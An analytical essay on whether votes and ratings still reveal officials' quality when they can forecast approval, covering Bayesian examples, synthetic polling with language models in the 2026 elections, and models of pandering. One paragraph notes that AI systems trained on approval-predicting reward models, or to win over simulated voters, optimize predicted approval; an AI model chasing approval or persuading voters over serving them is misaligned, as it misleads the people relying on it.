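# Does accountability still carry information when decision-makers optimize predicted approval?

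## What a vote or a rating can tell us

Accountability is an arrangement in which one party can reward or punish another for what it has done. Voters hold officials to account at elections, customers do much the same to firms through ratings, and AI developers adjust their systems according to how human raters judge the output. Each case depends on approval, a judgement by voters, customers or raters that rewards or punishes a decision-maker. People also read approval, such as an election result or a star rating, as evidence about what the public wants, who is competent and which policies work.

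That reading becomes harder to defend once decision-makers can forecast approval before they act. They can use polls, customer records and machine learning to predict how much approval each available option would receive, then choose the one with the highest predicted approval.

Suppose a mayor's staff run the options for each decision, such as a parking charge, a school merger or a bridge repair, through a statistical model of past polls and votes, and she picks whichever scores highest. Four years later she wins re-election comfortably. She learns that her forecasts were about right, which she already believed. Her voters know that the city chose popular options, but not whether she understood their needs or relied on good software. A neighbouring city that is thinking of copying her policies knows that people liked them, but still has to find out whether they worked.

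Approval informs both decision-makers and the public. Decision-makers learn what people want and how policies feel to those who live under them. No forecast fully replaces this, since a parent may like the idea of a school merger and change her mind after a year of longer bus rides. The public learns which decision-makers are good. Thousands of voters have each noticed something different (a broken promise, a quick repair), and the total lets each of them learn from what the others saw. They want to know the official's type, which is a hidden, lasting quality, such as competence, honesty or shared goals, that will still matter after the present decisions are over.

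With a good forecast, the mayor learns early most of what she would have learned from the vote, but her voters gain no information from the forecast and may now learn less from the vote.

### Discipline and selection

Approval can be useful even when nobody learns anything from it. Manin, Przeworski and Stokes open the *Introduction* to their 1999 collection on democratic accountability with James Madison's two aims for a constitution: to find wise and virtuous rulers, and to keep them virtuous while they hold office. Political economists now treat these as separate effects of elections, called selection and discipline. Selection affects who holds office, by keeping good types and removing poor ones. Discipline affects how officials behave in office, because they fear losing approval. Maskin and Tirole (2004) write in *The Politician and the Judge* that accountability lets the public "screen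 and discipline" officials, but warn that it may also induce them to pander. Fearon, in *Electoral Accountability and the Control of Politicians*, from the same 1999 collection, contrasts selecting good types with sanctioning poor performance.

Elections can discipline officials even when the results don't distinguish good officials from poor ones. Suppose all of them fear removal enough to keep the streets clean, and all are re-elected. Voters get clean streets but can't tell from the results which officials are good. Selection requires more information, because voters can keep good officials only if something sets them apart.

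*Accountability and Information in Elections* (Ashworth, Bueno de Mesquita and Friedenberg, 2017) models an incumbent who serves one term and then faces a voter, with the winner serving a second and last term. Because no election follows the second term, whoever holds office then makes the least effort possible. The voter therefore considers only whether the incumbent is more likely than the challenger to be a high type. Discipline can affect only the first term, so by election day the voter can gain only through selection. The paper also proves that stronger discipline can, under some conditions, leave the voter knowing less about types.

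Some theorists would put less weight on threats. *Political Representation*, an entry in the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*, describes the political theorist Jane Mansbridge's contrast between a "sanctions model", in which constituents monitor an official whose interests conflict with theirs, and a "selection model", in which they look for someone who already wants what they want. Under the selection model, accountability mostly means explaining one's reasons and answering questions about them. Mansbridge grants that real systems mix the two. If the mayor has to explain why she merged the schools, voters can judge her explanation as well as the merger's popularity. How much they learn from it depends on whether she can also predict which explanations will please them.

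### When approval is informative

An approval result is informative if it should change a reasonable observer's belief about something hidden. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, makes this exact. For an official who has won approval, it reads:

P(good | approval) = P(approval | good) × P(good) ÷ P(approval)

A single vote is weak evidence of an official's quality, even before anyone has a tool for forecasting approval. Suppose half of all officials are good, and that good officials win approval with probability 0.8 and poor ones with probability 0.4. The overall probability of winning approval is then 0.6. An observer who knows only that an official won should raise the probability that she is good from 50% to 67% (0.8 × 0.5 ÷ 0.6). If she lost, the observer should lower it to 25%. Averaged over both results, the observer gains about 0.12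 bits of information, where one bit would settle whether she is good.

If poor officials get a tool that raises their chance of approval to 0.8, the same as good officials', the result of a vote no longer helps distinguish the two. The belief that an official is good stays at 50% after a win or a loss. Average approval still rises from 0.6 to 0.8, so anyone who watches that figure will conclude that government has improved.

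The table covers these two cases and two others. Its last column assumes that winners stay in office and that a newcomer with an even chance of being good replaces each loser.

| Case | Approval of good / poor officials | Average approval | Belief after a win | Belief after a loss | Information (bits) | Good officials next term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tool | 0.8 / 0.4 | 0.60 | 67% | 25% | 0.12 | 60% |
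| Tool closes half the gap | 0.8 / 0.6 | 0.70 | 57% | 33% | 0.03 | 55% |
| Tool closes the whole gap | 0.8 / 0.8 | 0.80 | 50% | 50% | 0 | 50% |
| Tool helps both in proportion | 1.0 / 0.5 | 0.75 | 67% | 0% | 0.31 | 62.5% |

Closing half the gap destroys more than two thirds of the information. It has the same effect as randomly changing one win in ten to a loss and two losses in five to wins in the original results. Statisticians call one signal less informative than another, in David Blackwell's sense, when randomly scrambling the second in this way can produce the first. No observer can do better with the scrambled version, for any purpose.

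In the bottom row of the table, average approval also rises, but the observer learns more than before. A win is as informative as before, because good officials are still twice as likely as poor ones to win, and a loss now proves that the official is poor. High approval therefore doesn't by itself show that approval has stopped carrying information. Approval becomes less informative when a tool helps poor officials more than good ones.

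These figures all assume that the observer knows about the tool. Voters who have not heard of it will still read a win as 67% when the right figure is 50%. The only thing in the results that might make them suspicious is that so many officials now win.

Predictability and informativeness are separate properties of a vote. Suppose good officials always win and poor ones always lose. A campaign consultant who knows each official's type could call every race correctly, but an observer who doesn't know the type would still learn it from the result, gaining a full bit of information. If a coin toss decided each race instead, the winner would be unpredictable and the result would reveal nothing about type. If the consultant in the first case publishes her calls in advance, the result adds nothing, but only because the public already has the information from her calls. The test for a predictable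 result is therefore whether it would have been different had the official been of another type.

### Learning, choosing and changing

The mayor can use one forecasting model in three ways, and they have very different consequences for what her re-election means.

An official can use a forecast of public approval to learn what people want. For example, it might predict low approval for a parking charge in the outer districts. If her staff find that buses there run only once an hour, she can add buses before she introduces the charge. The forecast then serves the same purpose as a public meeting, but it is faster and covers more people. If competent officials make better use of such findings than incompetent ones do, votes and ratings may distinguish the two groups better than they did before officials had forecasts.

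The mayor can use the model to choose what will look good. Her engineers report that the bridge needs expensive work that no voter will notice for a decade. The model predicts higher approval for a swimming pool, so she builds the pool. This is pandering, which means choosing the popular option when her own information points to another. It brings her closer to the third row of the table. A mayor with no engineers, or no interest in their findings, would have built the same pool.

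Or she can use it to change what people approve of, by testing twenty descriptions of the parking charge and announcing the one that raises support the most, without changing the charge itself. It is hard to say whether this is manipulation, because political leaders have always shaped the opinions they answer to. *Political Representation* traces a long "constructivist" tradition, from Thomas Hobbes to the contemporary theorist Michael Saward, in which people's interests are formed partly by the claims that would-be representatives make about them. Disch (2011) identifies a resulting dilemma for research on responsiveness. Scholars expect policy to follow citizens' preferences, but then find that those preferences depend on context. If so, a close match between policy and opinion is weaker evidence of good representation than it looks, since leaders may have changed either one to fit the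 other. Not all constructivists deny that people have prior interests. Thomas Fossen argues that the represented can exist before representation and also be partly its product, which would leave prior interests that approval could accurately reflect.

Using the forecast to learn and using it to choose look the same to an outside observer. The staff enter the same options into the same model, and the mayor wins by the same margin. The two uses lead to different decisions only when the forecast conflicts with something the mayor knows and the public does not. To tell them apart, an observer has to find out what the engineers told her or wait ten years to see how the bridge holds up.

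### Officials who look ahead

Officials were acting on predictions of public reaction long before they had software for it. Friedrich (1937), in *Constitutional Government and Politics*, called this the rule of anticipated reactions. He argued that political influence is hard to observe because people under influence adjust before anything visible happens. Sir Eyre Crowe, a senior official at the British Foreign Office, said in private that public opinion had forced the Office to change its policy only once, in a dispute over Venezuela. Friedrich thought Crowe had forgotten that officials discussed almost daily how Parliament and the public would take each move. They seldom had to retreat because they had usually foreseen the reaction. Friedrich concluded that if an observer can trace even one reversal to a group, that group probably influenced the surrounding decisions too. A lack of defeats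 and reversals is therefore poor evidence that accountability is weak.

It is also poor evidence that accountability works well. Before the First World War, the foreign secretary, Edward Grey, hesitated to make clear that Britain would fight beside France and Russia because he expected the Liberal public's reaction to force the cabinet to resign. Crowe thought this a grave error, and others, including the French statesman Raymond Poincaré, later counted the hesitation as a major cause of the war. Friedrich accepted that Grey had read the public correctly, and called the result influence "of the most fatal sort". Whether a plain statement would have prevented the war is a question for historians. Grey's forecast was never tested either, because he acted on it and the cabinet never made the announcement that the public would have judged.

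Mansbridge calls this kind of conduct anticipatory representation. *Political Representation* compares it with "promissory" representation, in which voters judge officials by what they promised at the last election. An anticipatory representative tries to work out what voters will reward at the next election. Because people change their minds between elections, Mansbridge holds that the wishes they expressed last time should not dictate what a representative does now.

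On a hopeful view, this is democracy working. If the threat of removal is effective, officials avoid what would get them removed, and the public gets the policies it wants without having to throw anyone out. *Dynamic Representation* (Stimson, Mackuen and Erikson, 1995) provides the best-known evidence for this view. It compared changes in public opinion with changes in how liberal American policy was in the House, the Senate, the presidency and the Supreme Court. Policy followed opinion in all four, both because elections changed who governed and because those already in office adjusted to what they expected the next election to bring, which the paper calls "rational anticipation". The mix of the two differed by institution, as one would expect given that justices never face voters.

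More recent work casts doubt on how much individual legislators adjust to public opinion. *When Do Legislators Represent Their Constituents?* (Matsusaka 2025) examines votes on which a legislator's ideology conflicted with citizens' preferences. Legislators followed their ideology 72% of the time. Those in competitive districts and those eligible to run again were no more likely to vote with their constituents than against them, although they should have the most reason to fear the next election. This is compatible with the findings of Stimson and colleagues, who tracked the broad drift of policy over time, because turnover can produce much of that drift even if no sitting member changes course. But if Matsusaka is right, many legislators are not optimizing predicted approval on most votes, or at all. Voters would then be getting what they want mainly through selection, and the results would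 still carry information about type, because legislators who follow their own convictions reveal them.

The hopeful view also assumes that representatives are delegates, whose duty is to carry out the wishes of the people who elected them. For a delegate, an accurate forecast is a set of instructions, and following it is no fault. Edmund Burke told the electors of Bristol in 1774 that a representative owes them his judgement as well, and betrays them if he sacrifices it to their opinion. Whichever view is right, if every official follows the forecast, re-election cannot show which of them has any judgement to offer.

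### Goodhart's law

The general form of the worry comes from monetary policy. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a pattern in economic statistics "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes" (as quoted in Manheim and Garrabrant, *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, 2018). Most people know a looser version, that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. *goodhart as epistemologist*, an essay in the newsletter Back of Mind, objects that Goodhart could hardly have opposed targets in general, because he worked at the Bank of England. His claim was about what happens to regularities when someone starts to rely on them for control.

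In the worked example, good officials win approval twice as often as poor ones. Voters put pressure on this regularity when they make office depend on approval, as they have for as long as there have been elections. It can survive if governing well is the easiest way to win approval, but predictive models may give poor officials an easier way. Goodhart wrote only that regularities "tend to" collapse under pressure, and Manheim and Garrabrant stress that several distinct failures go under his name, so we can't tell from his law alone whether the mayor's city is in the third or fourth row of the table. That depends on how accurate the forecasts are and whether good officials gain as much from them as poor ones do.

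## How well approval can be predicted, and who acts on the forecasts

The mayor in the example had a forecast that was nearly always right. Real forecasts of approval are accurate on some questions and poor on others, and many officials who could get them for free don't look at them.

### From old polls to synthetic respondents

In 1960 the Simulmatics Corporation sold the Democrats a computer simulation of the American electorate. Ithiel de Sola Pool and Robert Abelson, two of the social scientists behind it, explained the method in *The Simulmatics Project* (1961). They took more than 100,000 interviews from old opinion polls, sorted the people into 480 types by traits such as region, religion and income, and worked out where each type stood on 52 kinds of issue. The polls could not show how people would vote if John F. Kennedy's Catholicism became a bitter issue, so they wrote rules that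 assumed, for instance, that some Protestant Democrats would desert him and some Catholic Republicans would vote for him. Their estimates for the states outside the South correlated at 0.82 with the November result.

The company told the campaign that Kennedy had already lost most of the votes he would lose over his religion, and that he had more to gain by confronting the prejudice openly. He did so in September, in a speech to Protestant ministers in Houston. But some of his advisers favoured that course anyway, and the historian Jill Lepore, in *If Then* (2020), doubts the company's claims to have influenced him.

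Simulmatics had to pool old polls because a single national poll reaches too few people in any one place. Statisticians now get round this with multilevel regression and post-stratification. They use a large survey to estimate how support varies with age, education, past vote and location, apply the estimates to every type of person in a district, and weight them by how many such people live there:

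district support = sum of (people of each type × predicted support among that type) ÷ total population

Suppose a ward has 6,000 car owners and 4,000 other residents, and the model predicts that 30% of the car owners and 60% of the others will back a parking charge. The estimate for the ward is 42%, even if the pollsters spoke to only six people there. The Argument's *Split Ticket 2026 Midterms Model* (2026) used a related method. It used monthly national surveys to measure how far each demographic group had swung since the presidential election, and combined the state, regional and national swings into an estimate for each race.

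A synthetic respondent goes a step further. It is a language model prompted or trained to answer as a described person would, so it can respond to questions that no survey has asked. Morris, Leff and Enns (2026), in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, describe how they built a synthetic poll, codenamed THESEUS, for the survey company Verasight:

1. They drew 1,000 records of adult citizens from census data, each with a real person's age, sex, race, education, income and location.
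2. They added facts about each person's area, such as its median income and its vote in 2020.
3. Census records say nothing about politics. The team therefore trained statistical models on about 15,000 real interviews and used them to give each record a likely party, ideology, 2024 vote, view of the economy and set of news habits.
4. They gave each profile to GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, which returned a probability for every possible answer. One profile might be 65% likely to approve of the president, 30% likely to disapprove and 5% likely not to know.
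5. They weighted the profiles to match the census and known political totals, then added up the answers as if real people had given them.

The third and fifth steps both depend on surveys of real people. Morris and colleagues put the cost of the interviews at $65,000 to $70,000, so a careful synthetic poll is not as cheap as it sounds. Increasing the number of profiles from 500 to 5,000 cut the average error only from 6.8 points to 6.7, because the error comes from how the model represents people, not from random sampling.

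### The 2026 elections as a test

A synthetic poll of a past election proves little about a model's ability to predict votes, since the model may have read the result in training. StatSocial's *Digital Twins Validation Benchmark Study 2*, the company's account of its own product, gives an average error of 3.3 points across more than 40 studies. Its example is the 2024 presidential vote, whose result any recent language model has had ample chance to learn. The simulated voters came within 0.7 points of each candidate's share.

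The 2026 midterms allowed a cleaner test. For Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?*, Morris, Leff and Enns forecast 14 competitive Senate races and froze the forecasts five weeks before the vote. For each state, they drew 1,000 personas from a table of 21 million combinations of traits, calibrated to the 2024 result and recent party identification figures. GPT-6-sol, a newer OpenAI model, then estimated how likely each persona was to vote for each candidate.

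The synthetic forecasts had a root-mean-square error, which gives large misses extra weight, of 8.3 points on the margin between the two parties, compared with 6.4 for polling averages from the same day. They leaned too Republican by 5.7 points on average, compared with 3.8 for the polls. The forecasts correctly predicted 9 of the 14 winners, and the polls predicted 10.

Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it had a commercial interest in this result. Its paper answers the question in its title with a flat no, but the data support that answer only narrowly. The difference of one correctly predicted winner in 14 is negligible, and about half of the gap in error comes from the synthetic forecasts' stronger Republican lean. After subtracting each method's average lean, the remaining error is about 6.0 points for the synthetic forecasts and 5.1 for the polls.

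The personas were less accurate at predicting how different groups would vote. They usually matched the direction of the divides estimated from a large survey of voters, but understated their size. Their errors were largest for young people, independents and people who had not voted in 2024, the groups a campaign most needs to predict accurately.

Jonaitis, Corcoran and colleagues (2026), in *Polling Without People*, tried a more elaborate method on the House elections. They gave their personas life stories and memories of major events, showed some of them the news, and led each through the mental steps people are thought to take when answering survey questions. The personas put the Democrats ahead by 18.7 points, compared with 8.7 in the polling average. The researchers interpreted the difference as a sign of leftward bias, which was reasonable before the vote. But Morris (2026), in *The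 bad news — and good news — about how the polls did*, reports that the Democrats were on course to win the national House vote by about 14 points, so the polls and the personas had missed by about the same amount in opposite directions.

This was probably luck. Jonaitis and colleagues had only one week of data and wide uncertainty, and Verasight's personas, also built with language models that year, leaned the other way in the same elections. Morris blames most of the polls' own miss on pollsters' guesses about who would vote. Anyone forecasting a vote has to estimate this, but it isn't needed to forecast opinion.

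Forecasters had little trouble with the simpler question of who would win the House. Morris and FiftyPlusOne (2026), in *FiftyPlusOne first among forecasters in calling 2026 U.S. House election*, gave the Democrats a 98% chance. The least confident forecast in their comparison gave them 84%, and prediction markets gave them about 94%.

Forecasts have a poorer record outside elections. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026) reports that synthetic surveys did badly in the Pew Research Center's own tests, especially for Republicans and Black adults. A companion chapter, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026), reports that they exaggerated the differences between demographic groups, whereas Verasight found that the differences were too small. Both findings can be right, because the error may vary by group. In the THESEUS tests, differences were understated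 most between parties, but were not understated for Black voters, the young or graduates. Users therefore have no simple correction to apply.

Repeating a synthetic survey doesn't reveal its error either. *Consistently Wrong* (CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break, 2026), a post on a research centre's blog, describes a study in which Steffen Jahn and colleagues ran a survey on plant-based meat in three weekly waves, alongside 21 synthetic versions made with three families of language model. The synthetic results could become very consistent when repeated without becoming equally close to people's answers. Small changes to the prompt can also shift the results. Kennedy, Shor and Austin (2026) found that putting the same information in a different order moved overall results by ten points or more.

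### Reactions to something new

Votes are unusually easy to predict. Pollsters have published thousands of results on how Americans feel about the president and the parties, and a voter's party, ideology and past vote account for over 95% of the variation in the answers. A mayor who wants to predict how people will react to a school merger has nothing comparable. Many residents have not formed an opinion, her opponents have not decided what to say about it, and nobody has yet ridden the bus to the merged school.

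THESEUS shows how fast accuracy falls away. Morris and colleagues asked it 16 questions and compared the answers with real surveys:

| Question | Average error (points) |
|---|---|
| Vote for the House | 1.8 |
| Approval of President Trump | 2.1 |
| Statehood for Washington, DC | 8.8 |
| Deportation policy | 9.2 |
| Chance of voting for a third-party candidate | 10.1 |
| Federal budget | 11.0 |
| Awareness of recent events in Venezuela | 12.8 |

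The two errors at the top are about as large as a second real poll of the same size would show. The American operation in Venezuela happened after the model's training, so the model had no information about it, and live news did not reliably help. In an earlier, simpler test, the same team asked a question closer to a mayor's work, whether to limit local zoning rules so that builders could put up more homes or to leave the rules alone. The synthetic respondents chose the wrong winner, overstated the support for both sides, and almost never said they didn't know. In another of the team's tests, on 52 questions mostly outside electoral politics, the average error was 14.5 points.

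These questions concern opinions that people already held when the team asked. Far fewer tests forecast the reaction to an unannounced policy and then compare the forecast with what people said once they heard of it. The closest large-scale test had favourable results. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 to predict 476 effects from 70 survey experiments on American samples, in which researchers had varied a message or description and recorded how the answers changed. The predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with the real effects and did just as well on studies unpublished when the model's training ended, though they tended to exaggerate the size of the effects. The mayor does something similar when she tests twenty descriptions of her parking charge.

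*Can AI predict what customers will buy?* (Popular AI, 2026) describes a study by Colgate-Palmolive and the consultancy PyMC Labs that used 57 surveys in which 9,300 people had rated ideas for personal-care products. AI-simulated shoppers reached about 90% of the reliability of the human surveys. However, the study compared their answers with what people said they would buy, not with what they bought.

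Digital twins are synthetic respondents modelled on particular people, and how accurate they seem depends on the measure. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) cites an early project that interviewed more than 1,000 people and built a twin of each. On a standard social survey, the twins matched those people's answers 85% as well as people match their own earlier answers. In the paper's own 19 studies, which used newer questions, the average correlation between a twin's answers and the real person's was about 0.2.

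These findings conflict less than they seem to. A model can predict which of two messages will do better on average while predicting any one listener's reaction poorly. And someone choosing between options only needs to know how they rank. A forecast that is five points too high for every option would embarrass a pollster, but it may not hurt a campaign, because it still ranks the options correctly.

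Forecast errors that differ from option to option do matter, and choosing the option with the highest forecast makes them worse. Suppose ten versions of a policy would each win 50% approval, and the forecast errors are independent with a standard deviation of 8 points, roughly what THESEUS's overall average error of 6.6 points implies. The highest of the ten forecasts will be about 62% on average. A mayor who adopts that version will, on average, get about 12 points less approval than forecast, and she will learn something from the public's reaction that her staff could not have told her.

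A forecast may also predict approval for the wrong date. Stockholm tried out a congestion charge in the first half of 2006. Jonas Eliasson, a transport economist who worked on the scheme, reports in *The Stockholm Congestion Charges* (2014) that only about a third of residents supported it just before it began. In September, after they had driven on emptier streets, 53% voted to keep it, and support later rose to around 70%. If the city had acted on an accurate forecast of approval on the day of the announcement, it would have dropped the idea. Predicting the later support would have required predicting the charge's effect on traffic as well.

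### Who uses the forecasts

Campaign strategists mostly describe synthetic voters as a future tool. At a Harvard event in September, reported in *You like Ike* (Pazzanese, 2026), Doug Sosnik, a former adviser to Bill Clinton, called 2028 "the first AI campaign". He and Sara Fagen, who worked for George W. Bush, expect pollsters to build synthetic groups for testing messages, especially for voters who avoid politics or don't answer the phone. Both have something to gain if people believe campaigning is about to change. But Fagen also said that the Bush campaign had already stopped working precinct by precinct in 2004 and used an algorithm to predict who was a supporter and who needed persuading, wherever they lived.

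Candidates' use of AI in 2026 was often closer to asking voters for their views than to forecasting them. Ace Parsi, a Democrat who ran for the House in West Virginia, told CBS News that he was "personally pretty against AI" but had decided to let chatbots text voters so that more people would feel heard (*Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, 2026). Such systems can hold thousands of conversations a day. They record what voters care about, and some also try to change voters' minds in the same conversation.

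Pollsters disagree about whether to use AI in place of survey respondents. Gallup has said it is studying synthetic respondents. Ipsos' *Marginal Moments* describes the firm's experiment with AI personas during the 2024 British general election. After reading statements by local candidates, four in five personas preferred a candidate from a party they had not favoured before, a higher rate than most canvassers would expect. Ipsos recommended the personas for early creative work but warned that they could not fully reproduce human decisions. Pew will not use them to measure opinion. In *How Pew Research Center is – and is not – using AI in our work*, Deane (2026) writes, "Real people, not machines, answer our surveys."

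There is little evidence that governments act on these forecasts. eWEEK's *The Quiet Rise of Synthetic Public Opinion in Government* (2025) reports that public bodies increasingly use AI to anticipate reactions, and gives rural voters' views of climate legislation and neighbourhood responses to zoning reform as examples. A trade-press account of a trend is weaker evidence than an official's explanation of a decision. But governments have commissioned private polls for decades, so it would be surprising if none had tried AI forecasts as a cheaper substitute.

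Firms and AI developers are the readiest to act on what people are likely to approve of. An online retailer can show two versions of a page to live customers and keep whichever sells more, without a theory of what customers think. AI developers train a reward model to predict which outputs people will approve of, then train the AI system to score well on it. This builds the forecast into the system's behavior, whereas the mayor's staff can ignore the forecasts they are given. Researchers have even trained language models to win over simulated voters.

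### Rules for simulated focus groups

*Fake Plastic Voters* (Novelli, Argota Sánchez-Vaquerizo and colleagues, 2026) gives political parties the fullest guidance on simulating focus groups with language models. In a focus group, a researcher brings a few people together to discuss a topic. Parties use these groups either to learn how voters make sense of an issue by watching them argue about it, or to compare messages or options quickly. The paper rules out simulation for the first purpose. Language models tend to agree with one another, drift out of character and drop minority views, so they cannot replace an argument between real people.

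Whether a simulation is suitable for comparing messages depends on how much harm a wrong result could do and how closely the simulation is based on data about real voters. The paper grades this basis in real data from G0 to G4. G0 is a language model told to play a voter, G1 uses personas built from real data, and in G2 real people check and correct the simulation. G3 is a mixed group, and G4 is a fully human group with AI assistance.

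| Purpose | Internal learning only | Real but reversible choices | High stakes, such as paid advertising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing messages and options | G0 or G1 | G1 or G2 | At least G2, and tests on real people before any launch |
| Understanding how voters form views | G4 | G4 | G4 |

In the paper's worked example, a party has three messages for swing voters and little money. It first tests them on data-based personas. Message A gets the strongest response but raises doubts about credibility, B comes second and C interests nobody. Because real spending will follow, the party runs three sessions with human swing voters. The example is stricter than the matrix, which would have allowed a more thoroughly checked simulation at that stage instead.

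Novelli and colleagues expect "results shopping", in which a party faction reruns a simulation until it gets the answer it wanted. They also fear that staff who seldom sit through a real focus group will forget how to interpret one, and will find this out during a crisis. Neither prediction has much evidence yet, though parties already do something similar to the first when they leak convenient findings from human focus groups.

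*Synthetic Voters Aren't Voters* (2026), in the trade magazine Campaigns & Elections, takes a similar view and warns campaign managers that plausible answers are more dangerous than silly ones. It cites a comparison with the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey, in which 48% of the statistical relationships in synthetic data differed significantly from those in the human data. Nearly a third of the relationships that differed had the opposite sign. A campaign that used such data to work out why people hold a view could easily push in the wrong direction. The article also mentions a Chilean study that got excellent results on some questions about trust.

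All this advice protects the party from inaccurate simulations, but voters may have more to fear from an accurate one. If a simulation reliably finds the explanation of the school merger that people like best, it counts as a suitable tool under the matrix, and a mayor who merged the schools for bad reasons can use it to explain herself as well as one who had good reasons. In *Here Come the Synthetic Voters* (Karpas, 2026), the communication scholar Jennifer Stromer-Galley also worries that leaders will reflect simulated opinion back to the public as if it were real.

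### Do better forecasts change what officials do?

Politicians misjudge what their voters want, so better forecasts could change what they do. In *Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion among Political Elites*, David Broockman and Christopher Skovron (2018) asked 3,765 American state-level politicians in 2012 and 2014 how much support nine policies had in their districts, and compared the guesses with estimates from survey data. Politicians of both parties thought their constituents were more conservative than they were. Republicans overestimated conservatism by more than Democrats did, even within the same district. Broockman and Skovron suggest that the bias may arise because Republican citizens had been especially likely to contact their legislators.

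In an earlier version of this work, from 2013, Broockman and Skovron surveyed candidates before and after an election and found no sign that the campaign or the result had made their guesses more accurate. Jean-Benoit Pilet and colleagues (2023) found the same bias in most of the 866 politicians they interviewed in Belgium, Canada, Germany and Switzerland.

So a forecast could help a lot. Two sets of field experiments tested what legislators do when given better information, with very different results.

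In the summer of 2008, New Mexico's governor called a special legislative session to consider his spending proposals. For *Can Learning Constituency Opinion Affect How Legislators Vote?* (2011), Daniel Butler and David Nickerson surveyed 10,690 residents about the proposals and sent a randomly chosen half of the legislators the results for their own districts. Those legislators were much more likely than the others to vote in line with their constituents. Random assignment makes this strong evidence that the information caused the difference, though New Mexico has only 112 legislators and the experiment covered one short session.

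Joshua Kalla and Ethan Porter (2021) tried something similar on a much larger scale in *Correcting Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion Among American Elected Officials*. In two experiments, they invited 2,346 legislators to use an online dashboard of their own constituents' opinions, based on a large national survey. Despite repeated efforts to reach them, only 11% looked. Those who did were no better afterwards at judging what their constituents thought.

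The experiments don't directly contradict each other, because Butler and Nickerson recorded votes while Kalla and Porter recorded beliefs. The New Mexico legislators got a few numbers about a bill they were about to vote on, and most of them probably had no settled view of local opinion on it. The dashboard covered familiar national issues, on which legislators have already taken sides and may not want to hear that their district disagrees. Butler and Adam Dynes (2016) found in survey experiments that officials discount the opinions of constituents who disagree with them, partly by assuming that they know less about the issue. Nobody has run the two designs side by side, but it seems likely that opinion data changes conduct when it is specific, timely and about something new, which is where synthetic forecasts are weakest.

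Kalla and Porter's result also fits Matsusaka's finding that legislators mostly put their own ideology first. An official who doesn't mean to follow opinion has little use for a better estimate of it. She may still want to know how to present a decision she has already made, and language models have so far done best on that kind of question.

Which officials use forecasts affects what voters can infer about their quality. In the earlier worked example, approval lost information when a tool helped poor officials more than good ones. If the one in nine legislators who opened the dashboard were the conscientious ones, forecasts would help good officials more, and winning would become better evidence of quality. If the officials most eager to use forecasts are those with no other reason to prefer one policy to another, winning would become worse evidence. Neither experiment was designed to find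 out which kind of official uses such tools.

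## Pandering: when the popular choice hides what officials know

In 1950 the governor of California, Earl Warren, proposed a law requiring every state employee to swear not to be a Communist. Seven months earlier he had denounced a move to demand loyalty oaths from the faculty of the University of California. Snyder (2011) reports an explanation from Kenneth Shotts, a political economist at Stanford. Warren was up for re-election, his opponent had made an issue of Communist influence, and polls showed that frightened voters wanted such laws. Warren's later writings show that he thought the oath would probably not work and went against the spirit of the First Amendment. The Korean War had also broken out in the meantime, so the election was not the only thing that had changed. But if Shotts is right, Warren pandered, and nobody could have told from the law what he thought of it.

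*Leadership and Pandering* (2001), by Brandice Canes-Wrone, Michael Herron and Kenneth Shotts, presents the best-known model of pandering. An official chooses between two policies. One is popular because voters think it is more likely to serve them well, but the official knows more than they do. An able official can see which policy is right, while a weak one has only a hint that is usually correct. Voters see her choice and may learn before the election how it turned out. They then keep her or elect a challenger, depending on who seems more likely to be able.

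In this model, the official may pander even though nobody is foolish or corrupt. Voters would rather she followed her own information, even against their opinion, and they interpret her choice as well as anyone could with what they know.

### A worked example

Suppose the popular policy is right with probability 0.7. Half the officials are able and know which policy is right. The other half are weak and get a hint that is 75% accurate. Officials care only about re-election, and the challenger also has an even chance of being able. For now, voters don't learn how the policy turned out.

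Able officials choose the unpopular policy 30% of the time, because that is how often it is right. Weak officials get a hint in its favour more often than that:

0.3 × 0.75 + 0.7 × 0.25 = 0.40

If weak officials follow their hints, choosing the unpopular policy therefore makes an official look less able. Voters who see the unpopular policy should lower their belief that the official is able from 50% to 43% (0.3 ÷ 0.7), and voters who see the popular policy should raise it to 54% (0.7 ÷ 1.3). Voters will re-elect officials who choose the popular policy and replace the rest.

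A weak official with an unpopular hint now has a reason to ignore it. But if weak officials always ignored such hints, only able ones would choose the unpopular policy, so choosing it would prove ability and weak officials would start choosing it again. The two pressures balance when weak officials follow an unpopular hint three times in four. They then choose the unpopular policy 30% of the time, as often as able officials do, so voters learn nothing about ability from the choice. This is a fixed point because voters read the choice correctly given how officials behave, and officials can't do better given how voters read it. In another, worse fixed point, all officials, including able ones, choose the popular policy because voters would take anything else as a sign of weakness.

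In the milder case, the damage to policy is small. An unpopular hint is right only 56% of the time, so when weak officials ignore a quarter of these hints, their success rate falls from 75% to about 74%. Voters lose all the evidence in the choice, but even if weak officials had followed their hints, voters could have used that evidence to raise the share of able officials in the next term only from 50% to 52.5%.

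Outcome feedback, where the public learns how a decision turned out before judging the official, is worth more. Able officials never fail in this example. If weak officials pander as before, voters who see the result put the chance that an official is able at about 58% after a success and zero after a failure. Weak officials who expect this have no reason to keep pandering, because when their hint favors the unpopular choice, they have a 56% chance of success if they follow it and 44% if they don't. Once they all follow their hints, voters' estimate after a success settles at 57%, and the share of able officials in the next term rises to 56%.

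This works only if voters see results very reliably. Suppose they learn the result with probability f, and otherwise re-elect only officials who chose the popular policy. A weak official with an unpopular hint wins with probability 0.56f if she follows it. If she chooses the popular policy, she wins with probability 0.44f + (1 − f), because she is also re-elected whenever the result stays hidden. Following the hint is better only if f is at least 8/9. Below that, weak officials still ignore one unpopular hint in four. Occasional feedback helps voters remove some officials who failed, but it doesn't improve how weak officials behave.

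Canes-Wrone and colleagues also showed that the temptation to pander depends on the challenger. The same numbers illustrate this if voters sometimes learn the result and are equally likely to learn it under either policy.

| Challenger's chance of being able | How the incumbent can win | What a weak incumbent does with an unpopular hint |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | With either policy, unless voters see it fail | Follows it |
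| 50% | With the popular policy unless voters see it fail, or with the unpopular one if they see it succeed | Sometimes ignores it |
| 55% | With either policy, but only if voters see it succeed | Follows it |

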